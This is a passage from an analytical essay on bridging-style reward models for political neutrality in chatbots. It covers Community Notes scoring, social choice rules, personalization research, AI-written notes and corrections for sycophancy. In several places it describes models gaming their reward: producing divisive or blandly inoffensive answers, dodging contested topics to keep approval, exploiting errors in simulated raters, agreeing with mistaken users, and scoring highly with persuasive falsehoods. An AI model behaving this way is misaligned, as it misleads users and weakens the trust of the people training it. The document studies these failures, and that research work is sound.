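The 0.68 and 0.69 are the balanced answer's real averages in the PARETO data. The divisive answer is invented, and nothing like it appears in the averages that Stray and colleagues report. Their one-sided arguments average only about 0.61 across the two camps, and Claude's default answers, the next highest after the balanced answer, average 0.67. The common score would therefore have favoured the balanced answer by 0.015 overall. But training pushes a language model towards whatever scores highest, and it might find one-sided answers that delight one camp while only mildly annoying the other.

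Community Notes has two further rules that a reward model lacks. The first is a score threshold of 0.40 for displaying a note, which neither of the two answers above would come close to reaching. But X can leave a post without a note, while a chatbot has to reply, so its training depends on which answer ranks higher. The second rule, a limit of 0.5 on a note's viewpoint factor, would not help much either. With the camps at −1 and +1 and ratings between 0 and 1, it would exclude only an answer that one camp unanimously approved and the other unanimously rejected.

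A developer could instead subtract a penalty for divisiveness:

$$r(x,y) = c_\theta(x,y) - \lambda\,|g_\theta(x,y)|.$$

The divisive answer has a viewpoint factor of −0.2 and the balanced one has −0.005, so the balanced answer gets the higher reward once $\lambda$ is above about 0.08. At $\lambda = 1$, the reward equals the lower of the two camps' ratings, which is the maximin rule. Choosing $\lambda$ means deciding how much one camp's approval should offset the other's disapproval, and that can't be determined from the ratings.

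This penalty is hard to apply to pairwise choices, because their formula contains only the difference between two answers' viewpoint factors. Adding the same constant to the factor of every answer to a prompt would change no prediction. A developer can therefore learn from the choices that answer A is further left than answer B, but not whether A leans left or B leans right. To measure divisiveness, the developer would need ratings on a scale, or a reference answer for each prompt that both camps are known to like equally. Adding a constant to the common score of every answer to a prompt would also change no prediction, but this doesn't matter because training compares answers to the same prompt.

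### Similar mathematics, used to personalize

Several research groups already train reward models that record who made each choice, to predict what each person wants. Their formulas are close to the one above.

Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, introduced a method called PReF. A neural network gives each answer several base scores, $\phi^1$ to $\phi^J$, and each person has a weight for each of them:

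$$r_i(x,y) = \sum_{j=1}^{J} \lambda_i^j\, \phi^j(x,y).$$

The bridging model is a special case of PReF with two base scores. Every rater has a weight of 1 on the first, and their viewpoint factor is their weight on the second. PReF itself does not fix any weight, so it has no separate common score. Shenfeld and colleagues point out that many combinations of weights and base scores give identical predictions, so a developer cannot simply treat one base score as the common part. Averaging the predicted rewards of typical left-wing and right-wing raters would avoid this difficulty, because the predictions are the same whichever combination training finds.

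PReF needs only 10 to 20 answers from a new user to estimate that person's weights. It chooses each question to reduce its uncertainty about the user as much as possible. In a test with real people, participants preferred GPT-4o's answers adapted with PReF to its default answers 67% of the time.

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, require each person's weights to be non-negative and add up to one. This seems to rule out an axis with opposite signs for left and right, but with two base scores $R_1$ and $R_2$ and a weight $w$ on the first, the formula rearranges to

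$$wR_1 + (1-w)R_2 = \frac{R_1+R_2}{2} + (2w-1)\,\frac{R_1-R_2}{2}.$$

The first term is a common score, and $2w-1$ is a viewpoint factor between −1 and +1. A developer could turn a fitted model of this kind into a bridging model by keeping only the first term. The resulting model would be politically neutral only if the two base scores represented camps equally far from the centre.

*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) starts from a case where 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% prefer another. Giving everyone the more popular answer leaves 49% dissatisfied every time, while choosing at random in proportion to popularity leaves everyone dissatisfied about half the time. The paper's solution is to find out which person is asking. Bridging would instead look for a third answer that both groups find acceptable,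 which the PARETO results suggest is often possible in politics.

*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) describes the newest version, which represents each person's preferences as a probability distribution instead of a point. The distribution narrows as the person makes more choices, and training gives less weight to choices whose reward is uncertain. This method predicted choices better than PReF and LoRe on three datasets. A bridging method could use the same idea to avoid treating someone as a committed partisan after two ratings.

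Personalization could make sycophancy worse on political questions. A personalized reward includes the viewpoint term for the user asking. Based on the PARETO averages, it would favour the argument for each user's own side, while the common score would favour the balanced answer for everyone.

Many personal preferences are harmless, however. Lee and colleagues give conciseness, formality and empathy as examples of what the base scores might capture. A developer could adapt an answer's length and tone to the user while scoring its political content on common approval, but would first have to separate style from politics. If conservative raters happened to prefer shorter answers, a single base score could easily reflect both brevity and politics.

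### Both camps must rate the same answers

The last row of the table has no common score for author-coupled labelling because two explanations fit the raters' choices equally well. If raters prefer answers from their own side, the viewpoint factor explains the whole lead of 1.39 and the common score is zero. If everyone prefers answers that agree with the prompt, the common score should account for the whole lead, and training on it would produce a sycophantic model.

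Choosing between these explanations requires ratings of the same answers by the other camp. Without those ratings, the penalties would still produce a definite number. With the weights that Community Notes uses, the model would attribute five-sixths of the lead to viewpoint and leave 0.23 in the common score. A reward model using that score would be much less sycophantic than one using the full lead of 1.39, but only because of an assumption built into the penalties.

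The two camps would need to rate enough of the same answers, on each kind of political prompt, for the neural network to learn how their reactions differ. Not every answer would need ratings from both camps, because the network generalizes between similar texts.

Each existing public dataset lacks something the method needs. In PRISM, participants wrote their own prompts, so the two camps did not judge the same answers. Stray and colleagues add that it does not record participants' positions on political issues. Inferring those positions from their choices would also be hard, because the average participant had only 5.7 conversations, according to Lee and colleagues. Community Alignment includes shared prompts, but they are not political.

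PARETO comes closest, because people on both sides rated the same answers, and a developer could use each person's recorded position on the issue as the viewpoint factor. However, nobody compared two answers to the same question, so a rater's tendency to score high or low doesn't cancel out. Random assignment should still stop that tendency from favouring any type of answer.

PARETO is also small for training, with 200 prompts against the 33,000 used for InstructGPT's reward model. If individual ratings typically differ from their camp's average by 0.3, an answer's common score based on 19 ratings would be uncertain by about 0.07, much more than the balanced answer's average lead of 0.015 over Claude's default. A network could reduce this noise by averaging over many answers, but PARETO is probably more useful for testing a bridging reward model than for training one.

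Community Notes itself has far more ratings of the same texts by opposed camps. But most of its notes are factual corrections to posts, and a reward model trained on them might not transfer to a question like whether abortion should be legal. There is also a legal obstacle, since X forbids using its content or programming interfaces to train a foundation or frontier model, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026).

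A developer collecting new data has to decide how many answers each person should rate. Barreto and colleagues derive a limit on how far a reward model's error on new people can differ from its error on the training data. For $m$ raters who each judge $n$ examples, the limit is roughly proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\left(\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{n} + V_{\text{between}}\right)},$$

where $V_{\text{within}}$ is how much the error varies between one person's choices and $V_{\text{between}}$ is how much it varies between people. More examples from the same people reduce only the first part. If the total number of examples is fixed, the limit is lowest when each comes from a different person.

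Estimating a person's viewpoint from their choices requires many choices from each person. If raters pick their own side's answer 80% of the time, one choice would identify a rater's side correctly 80% of the time, and the majority of five choices would do so 94% of the time. Asking raters for their position on the issue largely removes this requirement, so the developer can recruit many people who each judge only a few answers.

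Barreto and colleagues also show that when people agree, a model that distinguishes between them generally needs more data for no benefit. It would therefore make sense to use the viewpoint term only for contested subjects and keep the ordinary loss for uncontested ones, such as photosynthesis.

### Reinforcement Learning from Community Feedback

The nearest published proposal is in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025), by Li, De and colleagues, several of whom work on Community Notes at X. They suggest letting AI models write notes while people continue to decide which ones appear, and then training the models on those people's ratings. They call the training method Reinforcement Learning from Community Feedback.

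The reward model would first predict how different types of users would rate a draft note. The system would then calculate the note's expected common score from these simulated ratings and use it as the reward. Every draft would get simulated ratings from both camps, so training would not have to wait for real people to rate it. Accurate simulations would still require real ratings from both camps, and a language model in training could learn to exploit the simulations' errors.

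*Supernotes* (2024) describes a simpler use of simulated raters. The system predicts how individual Community Notes contributors would rate each candidate note, combines the predictions for a randomly drawn jury, and uses the result to pick the best candidate. It also rejects candidates that break basic principles of fact-checking. The method resembles best-of-$N$ selection and does not train the model that writes the notes. The system draws jurors uniformly from all contributors, so a larger camp will usually have more jurors.

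Li and colleagues warn that a model trained only to maximize the predicted score would quickly settle on safe, bland notes, a style they call "optimally inoffensive". The PARETO comments suggest this could also happen with chatbot answers. People praised balanced answers less often than default ones for being clear and concise. When they disliked balanced answers, they more often complained of false balance. One participant liked a default answer from Grok on gun control because it gave its view immediately, without sugar-coating.

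As a remedy, Li and colleagues suggest also rewarding notes that are new in style or approach the research differently. This might preserve some variety, but novelty is easy to produce without improving a note, so the bonus would need careful limits.

Li and colleagues also worry that a model could learn to write persuasive but wrong notes. As models improve, they could assemble convincing evidence for almost any claim, and raters from both camps might believe it. This risk is serious for any reward based on approval. The Claude 2 reward model, for example, gave persuasive falsehoods high scores. Bridging protects against this mainly when one camp has a reason to look for the error. Li and colleagues suggest having one AI attack a note and another defend it, so that human raters can judge the argument instead of evaluating the note from scratch.

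### A field test of AI-written notes

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, compared 1,614 notes by their own AI writer with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts. The notes received 108,169 ratings from 42,521 contributors.

Li and Bakker prompted existing models to write notes, without training them on bridging scores. They used Grok-4-fast to search for evidence and GPT-5-mini to decide whether a note was needed and write it. In the prompts, they asked for sources from across the political spectrum. They used bridging data only at the end, through ClaimOpinion, a filter X provides to screen draft notes. According to Miller and colleagues, X trained this filter on contributors' comments about notes and on whether the notes won approval.

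On a scale from 0 to 1, politically neutral contributors rated the AI notes 0.098 higher than the human ones, left-leaning contributors rated them 0.095 higher, and right-leaning contributors rated them only 0.012 higher. Averaging the left and right figures gives a common advantage of about 0.05, and half the difference between them gives a lean of about 0.04 towards the left. The AI notes were therefore more widely acceptable on average, but almost all of the advantage came from left-leaning and neutral contributors.

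A smaller share of the AI notes appeared on posts, 13% compared with 18% of the human notes. This comparison is unfair to the AI because it could write a note only after enough users had flagged a post, so its notes tended to come later and get fewer ratings. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only contributors who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18. Contributors who rated both an AI note and a human note on the same post gave them the same rating 71% of the time, and rated the AI note higher in 54% of the remaining cases.

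Contributors more often said the AI notes had good sources (58% against 51%) and less often called them argumentative or biased (15% against 22%), but they marked the two kinds of note as incorrect about equally often. The AI's advantage therefore seems to lie in sourcing and tone, which is relevant to the worry about persuasion. The study did not have fact-checkers verify the notes. Contributors also said more often that the AI notes were unnecessary, sometimes because the AI had taken a joke literally. R Street (2026) found the same complaint in its analysis of AI-written notes.

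In the field test, a well-instructed model without any bridging reward wrote notes that won somewhat broader approval than human-written ones. A training experiment would need to improve on that model's results, because comparing a trained model only with human writers would overstate the effect of training.

### A model trained on Community Notes data

SpaceXAI, which runs Community Notes, has gone further with its own AI writer, the Community Writer. Miller and colleagues report that it produced 52% of the notes that X displayed in June 2026. It uses two models, the standard Grok 4.20 and a version called CN Grok, which SpaceXAI trained further on Community Notes data to write notes people find helpful. This is the closest known case to training a language model on bridging results. However, Miller and colleagues do not disclose the reward or the training method, so CN Grok may have learned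 from common scores, from examples of successful notes or from something else.

The system's success does not show how much that training helped, because several other components also improve its results. One model predicts which posts are likely to get a successful note, and others reject weak drafts. Every minute after publication, another model checks the ratings, separated into left, neutral and right, and deletes notes that seem unlikely to succeed. For a random 10% of posts, the system could submit a note from each of the two writing models. Those posts could have tested the extra training fairly directly, but Miller and colleagues do not report how the two models compared.

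X's limits on submissions also reward the Community Writer for avoiding divisive subjects. An AI account can submit 50 notes a day if the percentage of its notes that succeed, minus the percentage rejected, is 10%, and 500 a day if the difference is 20%. An account can raise this figure by writing better notes or by choosing posts where agreement is easy. A chatbot trained on common approval could similarly raise its reward by giving vague answers about abortion or changing the subject.

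X seems likely to continue in this direction. Keith Coleman, who leads Community Notes, described a related feature as a way for models to keep learning from community feedback (Engadget, *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft*, 2026). Outside researchers can build their own AI writers, but X runs the six that dominate the programme (DiResta, *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, 2026).

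No published experiment appears to have compared a language model trained with a Community Notes-style common score as its reward to one trained on an ordinary reward from the same raters. Any claim about whether the method would reduce political slant in a real chatbot, or how it would affect sycophancy, is therefore still a prediction from the algebra.

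## How do other rules for combining divided ratings compare?

The common score gives two camps equal influence, but it is still an average, so one camp's enthusiasm can outweigh the other's dislike. Voting theory and online platforms for public discussion offer other rules. Some require broader support, and some do not produce a single answer for everyone.

### Five rules for choosing one answer

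As Siththaranjan and colleagues showed, ordinary reward training ranks answers by their Borda count, the chance that a random rater prefers an answer to a random alternative:

$$\text{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y'}\big[\Pr(y \text{ beats } y')\big].$$

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. When the training loss is at its minimum, a tiny change to any answer's score leaves the loss unchanged, which requires

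$$\mathbb{E}_{y'}\big[\sigma(r(y) - r(y'))\big] = \text{Borda}(y).$$

The left side increases with $r(y)$, so the answer with the higher Borda count must have the higher score. The proof assumes unlimited data and a model that can give any answer any score.

The other four rules use ratings. If $s_g(y)$ is group $g$'s average approval of answer $y$, from 0 to 1, and $w_g$ is the group's share of the rater pool, the average rating is $\sum_g w_g s_g(y)$. The classic argument for averaging is a theorem that Harsanyi published in 1955, which *The Sign Estimator* (2025) applies to reward models. The theorem assumes that individuals and society all choose consistently between gambles, that society treats everyone alike, and that society is indifferent whenever every individual is. Under these assumptions, society's score for an outcome must be the sum of the individuals' scores. Ratings on a five-point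 scale are only a rough substitute for the scores in the theorem.

Maximin ranks answers by $\min_g s_g(y)$, the approval rate in the least satisfied group. Remesh, a discussion platform the United Nations used for peacebuilding in Libya, ranks statements this way. Polis, a platform that informed Taiwan's ride-sharing policy, instead ranks them by the product of the groups' approval rates, $\prod_g s_g(y)$.

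Remesh and Polis score different patterns of support highly. In *The Structure of Bridging*, Blair, de Raaij and colleagues imagine a population of 100 people, split into camps of 70 and 30, in which 60 people approve of a statement. The Remesh score is highest when 60% of each camp approves. The Polis score is highest when 30 people from each camp approve, which is everyone in the smaller camp and 43% of the larger one.

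Maximum equal approval starts from $\mathcal{P}$, the set of answers where neither side's approval can rise without the other's falling, and selects the one with the smallest gap:

$$y^* = \arg\min_{y \in \mathcal{P}} |s_1(y) - s_2(y)|.$$

Stray and colleagues argue that maximum equal approval would match maximin if a developer could test endless small variations of an answer. With only a few answers, the two rules can differ. If one answer gets 0.70 and 0.65 from the two sides and another gets 0.64 and 0.66, maximin selects the first and maximum equal approval selects the second.

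### Three answers and one pool

The averages from the PARETO study show how the rules differ. The conservative argument scored 0.74 with conservatives and 0.48 with liberals, the liberal argument scored 0.47 and 0.75, and the balanced answer scored 0.68 and 0.69. Suppose 60% of the raters are liberal.

PARETO contains no pairwise choices, so the Borda count assumes that every rater prefers their own side's argument, then the balanced answer, then the other side's argument. The maximin and Polis figures are also approximations, because the platforms use the share of people who approve and PARETO reports average ratings.

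| Rule | Conservative argument | Liberal argument | Balanced answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise choices (Borda count) | 0.40 | **0.60** | 0.50 |
| Average rating | 0.58 | 0.64 | **0.69** |
| Maximin | 0.48 | 0.47 | **0.68** |
| Polis product | 0.36 | 0.35 | **0.47** |
| Gap between sides (smallest wins) | 0.26 | 0.28 | **0.01** |

Only the pairwise choices favour the liberal argument, as they would with any liberal majority. The average favours the balanced answer until one side reaches the 78% threshold calculated earlier. The last three rules ignore how many raters are on each side, so they select the balanced answer whatever the split.

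The invented divisive answer in the previous section beat the balanced one on common score, but it loses under both maximin (0.50 against 0.68) and the Polis product (0.45 against 0.47).

The pairwise result depends heavily on the assumed choices. PARETO participants rated their own side's argument only 0.06 higher than the balanced answer on average, so many of them might choose the balanced one. Suppose a share $q$ of each camp prefers its own argument to the balanced answer, and everyone still ranks the opposing argument last. The liberal argument then has the higher Borda count only if

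$$0.6(1+q) > 2 - q,$$

which requires $q$ to be above 87.5%.

The result also depends on which other answers raters see. Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda count usually favours compromises over polarizing answers. The table seems to contradict this, but three answers leave little room for the effect to appear. Grok's default answer, which scored 0.60 with conservatives and 0.61 with liberals, can be added as a fourth. If each camp ranks the four answers by its average ratings, everyone prefers the balanced answer to Grok's, while conservatives prefer Grok's to the liberal argument. The balanced answer's count then rises to 67%, and the liberal argument's stays at 60%.

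When all eight PARETO answers are included, the default answers from Claude and GPT rank first and second, at about 67% and 66%, and the balanced answer falls to 56%. Liberals rated those two defaults only 0.01 and 0.03 higher than the balanced answer, but a pairwise choice counts the same however small the difference in ratings.

### Choices hide how much people care

Using a different rule on the same pooled choices would not necessarily help. In the three-answer example, the liberal argument is the Condorcet winner, meaning that it beats each alternative in a majority vote, and several well-known rules always select such an option. Yet when raters give ratings instead of choices, even a plain average selects the balanced answer. Whether developers record how strongly raters approve of each answer may therefore matter as much as which rule they use.

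Recording each rater's camp would also help. The liberal argument wins all its comparisons among liberals and none among conservatives, while the balanced answer wins half in each camp. Applying maximin to these win rates would select the balanced answer.

Collecting more anonymous choices cannot replace this information. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of the average ratings from pairwise choices, even with unlimited data. Halpern and colleagues report that, under fairly mild conditions, two comparisons from each rater, instead of one, are enough to identify the types of rater in the pool. The time a rater takes to decide may also indicate how strongly they feel.

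Raters can easily exaggerate, however. If the liberals in the example lowered their rating of the balanced answer from 0.69 to 0.60, the liberal argument would have the highest average. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, point out that users of online rating systems may give extreme scores to sway the result. They design a system of costs that makes honest reporting a rater's best strategy, though it relies on a particular model of what raters want.

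Raters can manipulate pairwise choices too. In the four-answer example, liberals could make their own argument win by pretending to prefer Grok's answer to the balanced one.

### What social choice theory proves about reward learning

Many theorists think a voting rule should select the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, note that ordinary reward training can fail to do this. It fails in the four-answer example, where the liberal argument beats every alternative 60:40 but has a lower Borda count than the balanced answer.

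Xiao and colleagues show that developers can guarantee that the Condorcet winner ranks first by replacing the raters' split votes on each pair with the majority's choice before training. This is equivalent to the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many majority contests they win. On a divided political question, the rule can rank the larger camp's favourite first, so a property that theorists usually want may work against bridging. If each pair has only one label, the guarantee holds without this replacement, but the "majority" is then the one rater who judged that pair.

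Reward training is also sensitive to near-duplicates. Suppose a left-leaning language model writes four versions of the liberal argument, and raters are indifferent between them. With the other three answers unchanged, the liberal versions now beat the balanced answer by 55% to 53%. The starting model's slant can therefore affect the scores even if the raters stay the same. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to an answer when there are many similar answers, but the developer still has to decide which answers count as similar.

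No real reward model can give every answer its own independent score. A further theorem shows that a model with this limit can rank an answer below one that every rater likes less, because the same parameters have to fit all the comparisons and the best overall fit may get a unanimous one wrong. The theorem does not show that such cases are common.

Theorists have also calculated how much satisfaction a rule can lose because it uses only raters' choices. They measure this loss by the rule's distortion, which is the worst-case ratio of the highest average satisfaction any answer could achieve to the average the rule achieves. Suppose each rater's satisfaction lies between 0 and 1, and the log-odds of choosing one answer over another are $\eta$ times the difference in satisfaction. When $\eta$ is large, raters nearly always choose the answer they like more, so their choices reveal little about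 how much more they like it.

Without the penalty for drift, the worst-case distortion of ordinary reward training is at least about $\eta$ and grows no faster than $\eta^2$. With one comparison per rater, no rule can guarantee less than about $\eta/2$. Nash learning from human feedback reaches that limit by using a mixture of answers that no other mixture beats on average. But in the three-answer example, it would give everyone the liberal argument, so a good worst-case guarantee does not make a rule suitable for bridging.

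### What it proves about bridging

Polis and Remesh each rely on a single division of people into groups. Blair and colleagues propose using many divisions instead. Each statement $y$ divides people into those who approve of it and those who don't, and another statement $x$ scores well if both groups approve of it.

They prove that a bridging score must be an average over these divisions if it satisfies three conditions. Combining two sets of statements must average their scores in proportion to the sets' sizes, swapping people's identities must not matter, and duplicating the whole population must change nothing. One score of this kind is pairwise disagreement:

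$$B(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{y} 4\,w_y(1-w_y)\,a_{x|y}\,a_{x|\bar y}.$$

Here $m$ is the number of statements, $w_y$ is the share of people who approve of $y$, and $a_{x|y}$ and $a_{x|\bar y}$ are the approval rates for $x$ among those who approve and disapprove of $y$. Blair and colleagues prove that the formula is equivalent to adding up how often each pair of $x$'s supporters disagree about other statements. It therefore closely matches the informal idea of bridging, and it can be computed without knowing anyone's party.

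In tests on French election surveys and a Polis discussion, their scores were also more stable than the Polis method's when votes were missing. Using this approach for a reward model would require each rater to judge several answers that others had also judged. The theorems specify which patterns of approval should score well, but do not address whether the winning statements are accurate.

### Experiments with language models

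In 2022, Bakker and colleagues at DeepMind trained a language model to write statements that a small group with differing opinions could accept. A reward model predicted each member's preference for a draft, and the system combined the predictions into a score for the group.

Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025) compared several rules in *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*. They trained a small model, Gemma-2B, to predict how people would answer survey questions, such as whether Germany has too much influence in the European Union. Each country was a group with its own reward model. For each prediction, they combined the countries' rewards by taking the lowest, the highest or the average, or by using an adaptive rule that gave more weight to countries the model had previously matched poorly.

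The adaptive rule consistently gave the fairest results, and its overall match with the countries' opinions was competitive. But Srewa and colleagues measured fairness by how similar the countries' rewards were, so a model that served every country equally badly would get a perfect score. Predicting survey answers is also quite different from writing an answer about abortion that people on both sides would accept. Neither experiment had liberals and conservatives rate the political answers of chatbots trained under different rules.

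### Small vetoes and disputed groups

Maximin gives every group the same power, however small. Suppose one group, with 95% of the raters, rates an answer 0.9, and the other group, with 5%, rates it 0.4. Both groups rate a second answer 0.5. Maximin selects the second answer, although the first averages 0.875. A small organized group could exploit this by giving low ratings to everything except its favourite.

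Blair and colleagues discuss a family of rules between the average and maximin. One raises each group's approval to the power of its population share and multiplies the results. It would score the two answers about 0.86 and 0.50, so the small camp would no longer have a veto. Blair and colleagues also cite work arguing that large, like-minded groups should be able to block proposals, which is easier to defend than giving every group that power, whatever its size.

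Stray and colleagues defend giving the two sides equal weight partly because minorities often have less power. Some critics of formal equality object that treating a powerful side and a weak one alike can preserve the imbalance between them. Stray and colleagues reply that people often dispute which side is more powerful, and that favouring either would make it harder to keep both using the same source of information. They accept that equal approval may sometimes be the wrong standard.

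The result can also depend on how the developer divides raters into groups. Suppose 80% of liberals, 80% of secular conservatives and 20% of religious conservatives approve of an answer, and the two conservative groups are the same size. The lowest approval rate in any group is 50% if the developer counts all conservatives as one group, but 20% if it counts them as two.

Stray and colleagues suggest choosing a number of sides, $k$, and guaranteeing representation to any like-minded group that makes up at least $1/k$ of the population. This makes the cutoff explicit, but someone still has to choose $k$. Pairwise disagreement avoids fixed camps, but it averages over the divisions on every statement. If most of the answers in a dataset are about taxes, divisions over taxes will largely determine which answers count as bridging.

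### False balance

Rules that reward approval from both sides can favor an answer that treats a settled fact as an open question. Suppose one camp gives 0.85 and the other gives 0.40 to an accurate answer about whether the climate is changing, while both give 0.60 to an answer that calls the matter undecided. Maximin, the Polis product and maximum equal approval all select the misleading answer. In an evenly divided pool, the average selects the accurate one, by 0.625 to 0.60.

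PARETO avoids this problem because its questions are about values. Some participants still complained of false balance, but balanced answers received very low ratings in only 4% of cases, compared with 7% for default answers and 14% for one-sided ones.

Stray and colleagues hypothesise that maximum equal approval will encourage accuracy because people will object to misleading arguments from the other side, but they leave testing this to future work. The hypothesis seems more plausible when people can recognise a misleading argument than when one camp sincerely believes it.

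Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, originally proposed asking people whether an answer fairly represents their view among others, which is a narrower question than whether they approve of the answer. He thought only significant positions, mainly those that many people hold, deserve representation, and that it would be tiresome to qualify every statement that the earth is round. This rule would exclude most fringe beliefs but could include a falsehood if enough people believed it.

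Asking raters about fairness may not produce high approval either. People with strong views tend to see even-handed coverage as biased against them, which psychologists call the hostile media effect. Stray speculated that the best possible answer to whether the war in Gaza is a genocide might win approval from only 20% of each side.

### Keeping several rewards

Developers could also train a model to vary its answers instead of looking for one that suits everyone. In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) aim for a proportional rule, under which the model would give each answer with a probability equal to the share of people who rank it first.

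Kim and colleagues prove that pooled choices do not contain enough information to do this exactly, because different populations can produce the same choices. Their method estimates which populations fit the choices, then aims to satisfy

$$\pi(y_k) \geq \alpha\, w_k,$$

where $w_k$ is the share of people who rank answer $y_k$ first, $\pi(y_k)$ is the probability that the model gives it, and $\alpha$ measures how close the result is to full proportionality. The method also limits how much any group can gain by misreporting its preferences, with a looser limit for larger groups.

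In the three-answer example, an exactly proportional rule would produce the liberal argument 60% of the time and the conservative argument 40%. It would never produce the balanced answer, because nobody ranks it first. Average approval would be 0.64 among liberals and 0.58 among conservatives, lower in both camps than if everyone received the balanced answer.

Another method trains several reward models and gives each a weight $\alpha_j$. Halpern, Micha and colleagues, in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, choose the models and weights so that, for every pair of answers,

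$$\sum_j \alpha_j\,\mathbf{1}\{r_j(a) > r_j(b)\} \approx \Pr(a \text{ beats } b).$$

In the example, two reward models would be enough, one with a weight of 0.6 that ranks the answers as liberals do and one with a weight of 0.4 that ranks them as conservatives do. In general, the number of models needed to reach an average squared error of $\varepsilon$ grows no faster than $1/\varepsilon$. In the researchers' experiments, these sets of models reproduced raters' disagreements more accurately than the best possible single reward could.

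The method does not require rater identities, but several raters have to judge each pair to show how much they disagree. It cannot reliably identify the real camps, because many different sets of viewpoints would produce the same choices.

A developer could train a separate chatbot on each reward, then combine the chatbots' answers into one, pick a chatbot at random for each question, or let users choose. The case for user choice is strongest on questions of value, where neither side has an obvious reason to accept the other's compromise. A person who wants the best case for school vouchers can reasonably ask for it, and an openly labelled viewpoint is easier to recognise than a hidden slant. Stray and colleagues also see a place for AI that argues for a cause, as long as people have some widely trusted neutral models.

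The PARETO averages suggest that this would raise users' approval only slightly. Someone who always selects an agreeable chatbot may also rarely meet a good opposing argument. The paper on calibrated rewards recommends keeping the number of models small, partly to avoid such echo chambers. Chatbots would then match each user's opinions less closely, but one trained on a single camp's ratings could still repeat that camp's factual errors to the people most likely to believe them.

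## What could correct the bias that both camps share?

The rules compared so far favor answers that opposed camps approve of, so they cannot remove a preference that both camps share. Suppose each camp rates a plain, accurate answer 0.65. A second answer contains an error, and each camp would rate it 0.60 for its content alone, but adds 0.10 for its warm, confident tone, for a total of 0.70. The second answer has the higher average, maximin score and Polis product. Maximum equal approval also selects it, because both camps approve of it more than the accurate answer. A penalty for divisiveness makes no difference, since neither answer divides the camps.

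Balancing the rater pool between the two camps does not correct a bias they share, because balance cancels only errors in opposite directions. Ratings alone cannot reveal the bias either, because both camps would rate a slightly worse answer with a slightly more appealing tone the same as a better answer. Correcting the bias requires information beyond the ratings, such as a check on whether the answer endorses the user's claim.

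If raters in both camps prefer answers that defer to the user, training on their feedback leads directly to sycophancy. A preference for warmth or confident prose can have the same effect indirectly, if answers that agree with the user also tend to sound warmer.

### Strain that raters share

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes that working conditions could give raters a shared taste. Raters who work under stress, or who read distressing material for hours, might begin to favour answers that offer immediate comfort and validation. Suppose a share $f$ of judgements comes from raters in this state, and the state raises the chance of choosing the validating answer by $\delta$. The pool then chooses that answer with probability $p_0 + f\delta$, where $p_0$ is the probability when no rater is in this state. If $f$ is 20% and $\delta$ is 15 percentage points, an even split becomes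 53:47. This gives the validating answer a reward lead of 0.12, which would multiply its odds by about 1.6 at an optimization strength of $k=4$.

Hiring more raters does not shrink this shift, even if they all work independently. Shared conditions add a different problem, because correlated judgements contain less information than their number suggests. With 1,000 raters in groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the effective number of independent raters is

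$$\frac{1000}{1 + 199 \times 0.1} \approx 48.$$

The correlation does not make the shift larger, but it makes the shift harder to measure precisely.

Measuring agreement between raters would not reveal a shared bias, because people with the same bias agree with each other. Two raters who choose between two answers at random agree 50% of the time. If a shared taste leads each to pick the warmer answer 80% of the time, they agree 68% of the time, and a developer might conclude that the data had improved.

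All the numbers for strain and correlation are illustrative. The paper offers a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but no data from raters. Most of its evidence that labelling causes strain comes from content moderation. It suggests looking for preferences that drift during a session, or that change for many raters at once, after allowing for changes in topic, model and instructions. Timestamps would be enough for some of these checks. The most direct test is whether raters prefer validation more as they see more disturbing content, and it requires records that only companies and their contractors have.

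This kind of audit could be used with any method of combining ratings, including bridging. It would not correct slant, and it would help with sycophancy only where strain was making raters favour agreement. It would also miss any taste raters already had on their first day, because it would not show up as drift.

### Subtracting points for false agreement

If a reward model scores agreement with a mistaken user too highly, a developer can subtract the excess. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction that stops optimization from increasing sycophancy. As before, let $A(x,y)$ be 1 if the answer endorses the user's stance and 0 if it does not. On prompts that signal a false stance, the corrected reward is

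$$r_{\text{corr}}(x,y) = r_\theta(x,y) - \lambda(x)\,A(x,y), \qquad \lambda(x) = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{k}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_0$ are again the average optimization weights of agreeing answers and corrections. On all other prompts the reward stays the same.

In the earlier example, the starting model agreed with a mistaken user 30% of the time, and every agreeing answer scored 0.5 above every correction. The formula gives a penalty of 0.5, which keeps agreement at 30% instead of letting it rise to 76% at $k=4$. When scores vary more, the penalty can depend on the strength of optimization. In the example where a few corrections had exceptionally high scores, the penalty is 0.59 at $k=0.2$ and zero at $k=1$, because strong optimization already favours the corrections.

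With exact optimization, the corrected model endorses the false stance no more often than the starting model did. Shapira and colleagues also prove that, among models that meet this condition, it is the closest to the one ordinary training would have produced. The penalty changes the balance between agreeing answers and corrections, but not the relative probabilities within either group. The model therefore keeps what it learned about clarity or style within each group.

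This guarantee is modest if the starting model is already sycophantic. The open models that Yang and colleagues tested agreed with their users 80–92% of the time on the opinion test before preference training, and a penalty that only prevents an increase would leave them at that rate. A developer could choose a larger penalty to reduce agreement. In the 30% example, reducing it to 10% at $k=1$ would take a penalty of 1.85.

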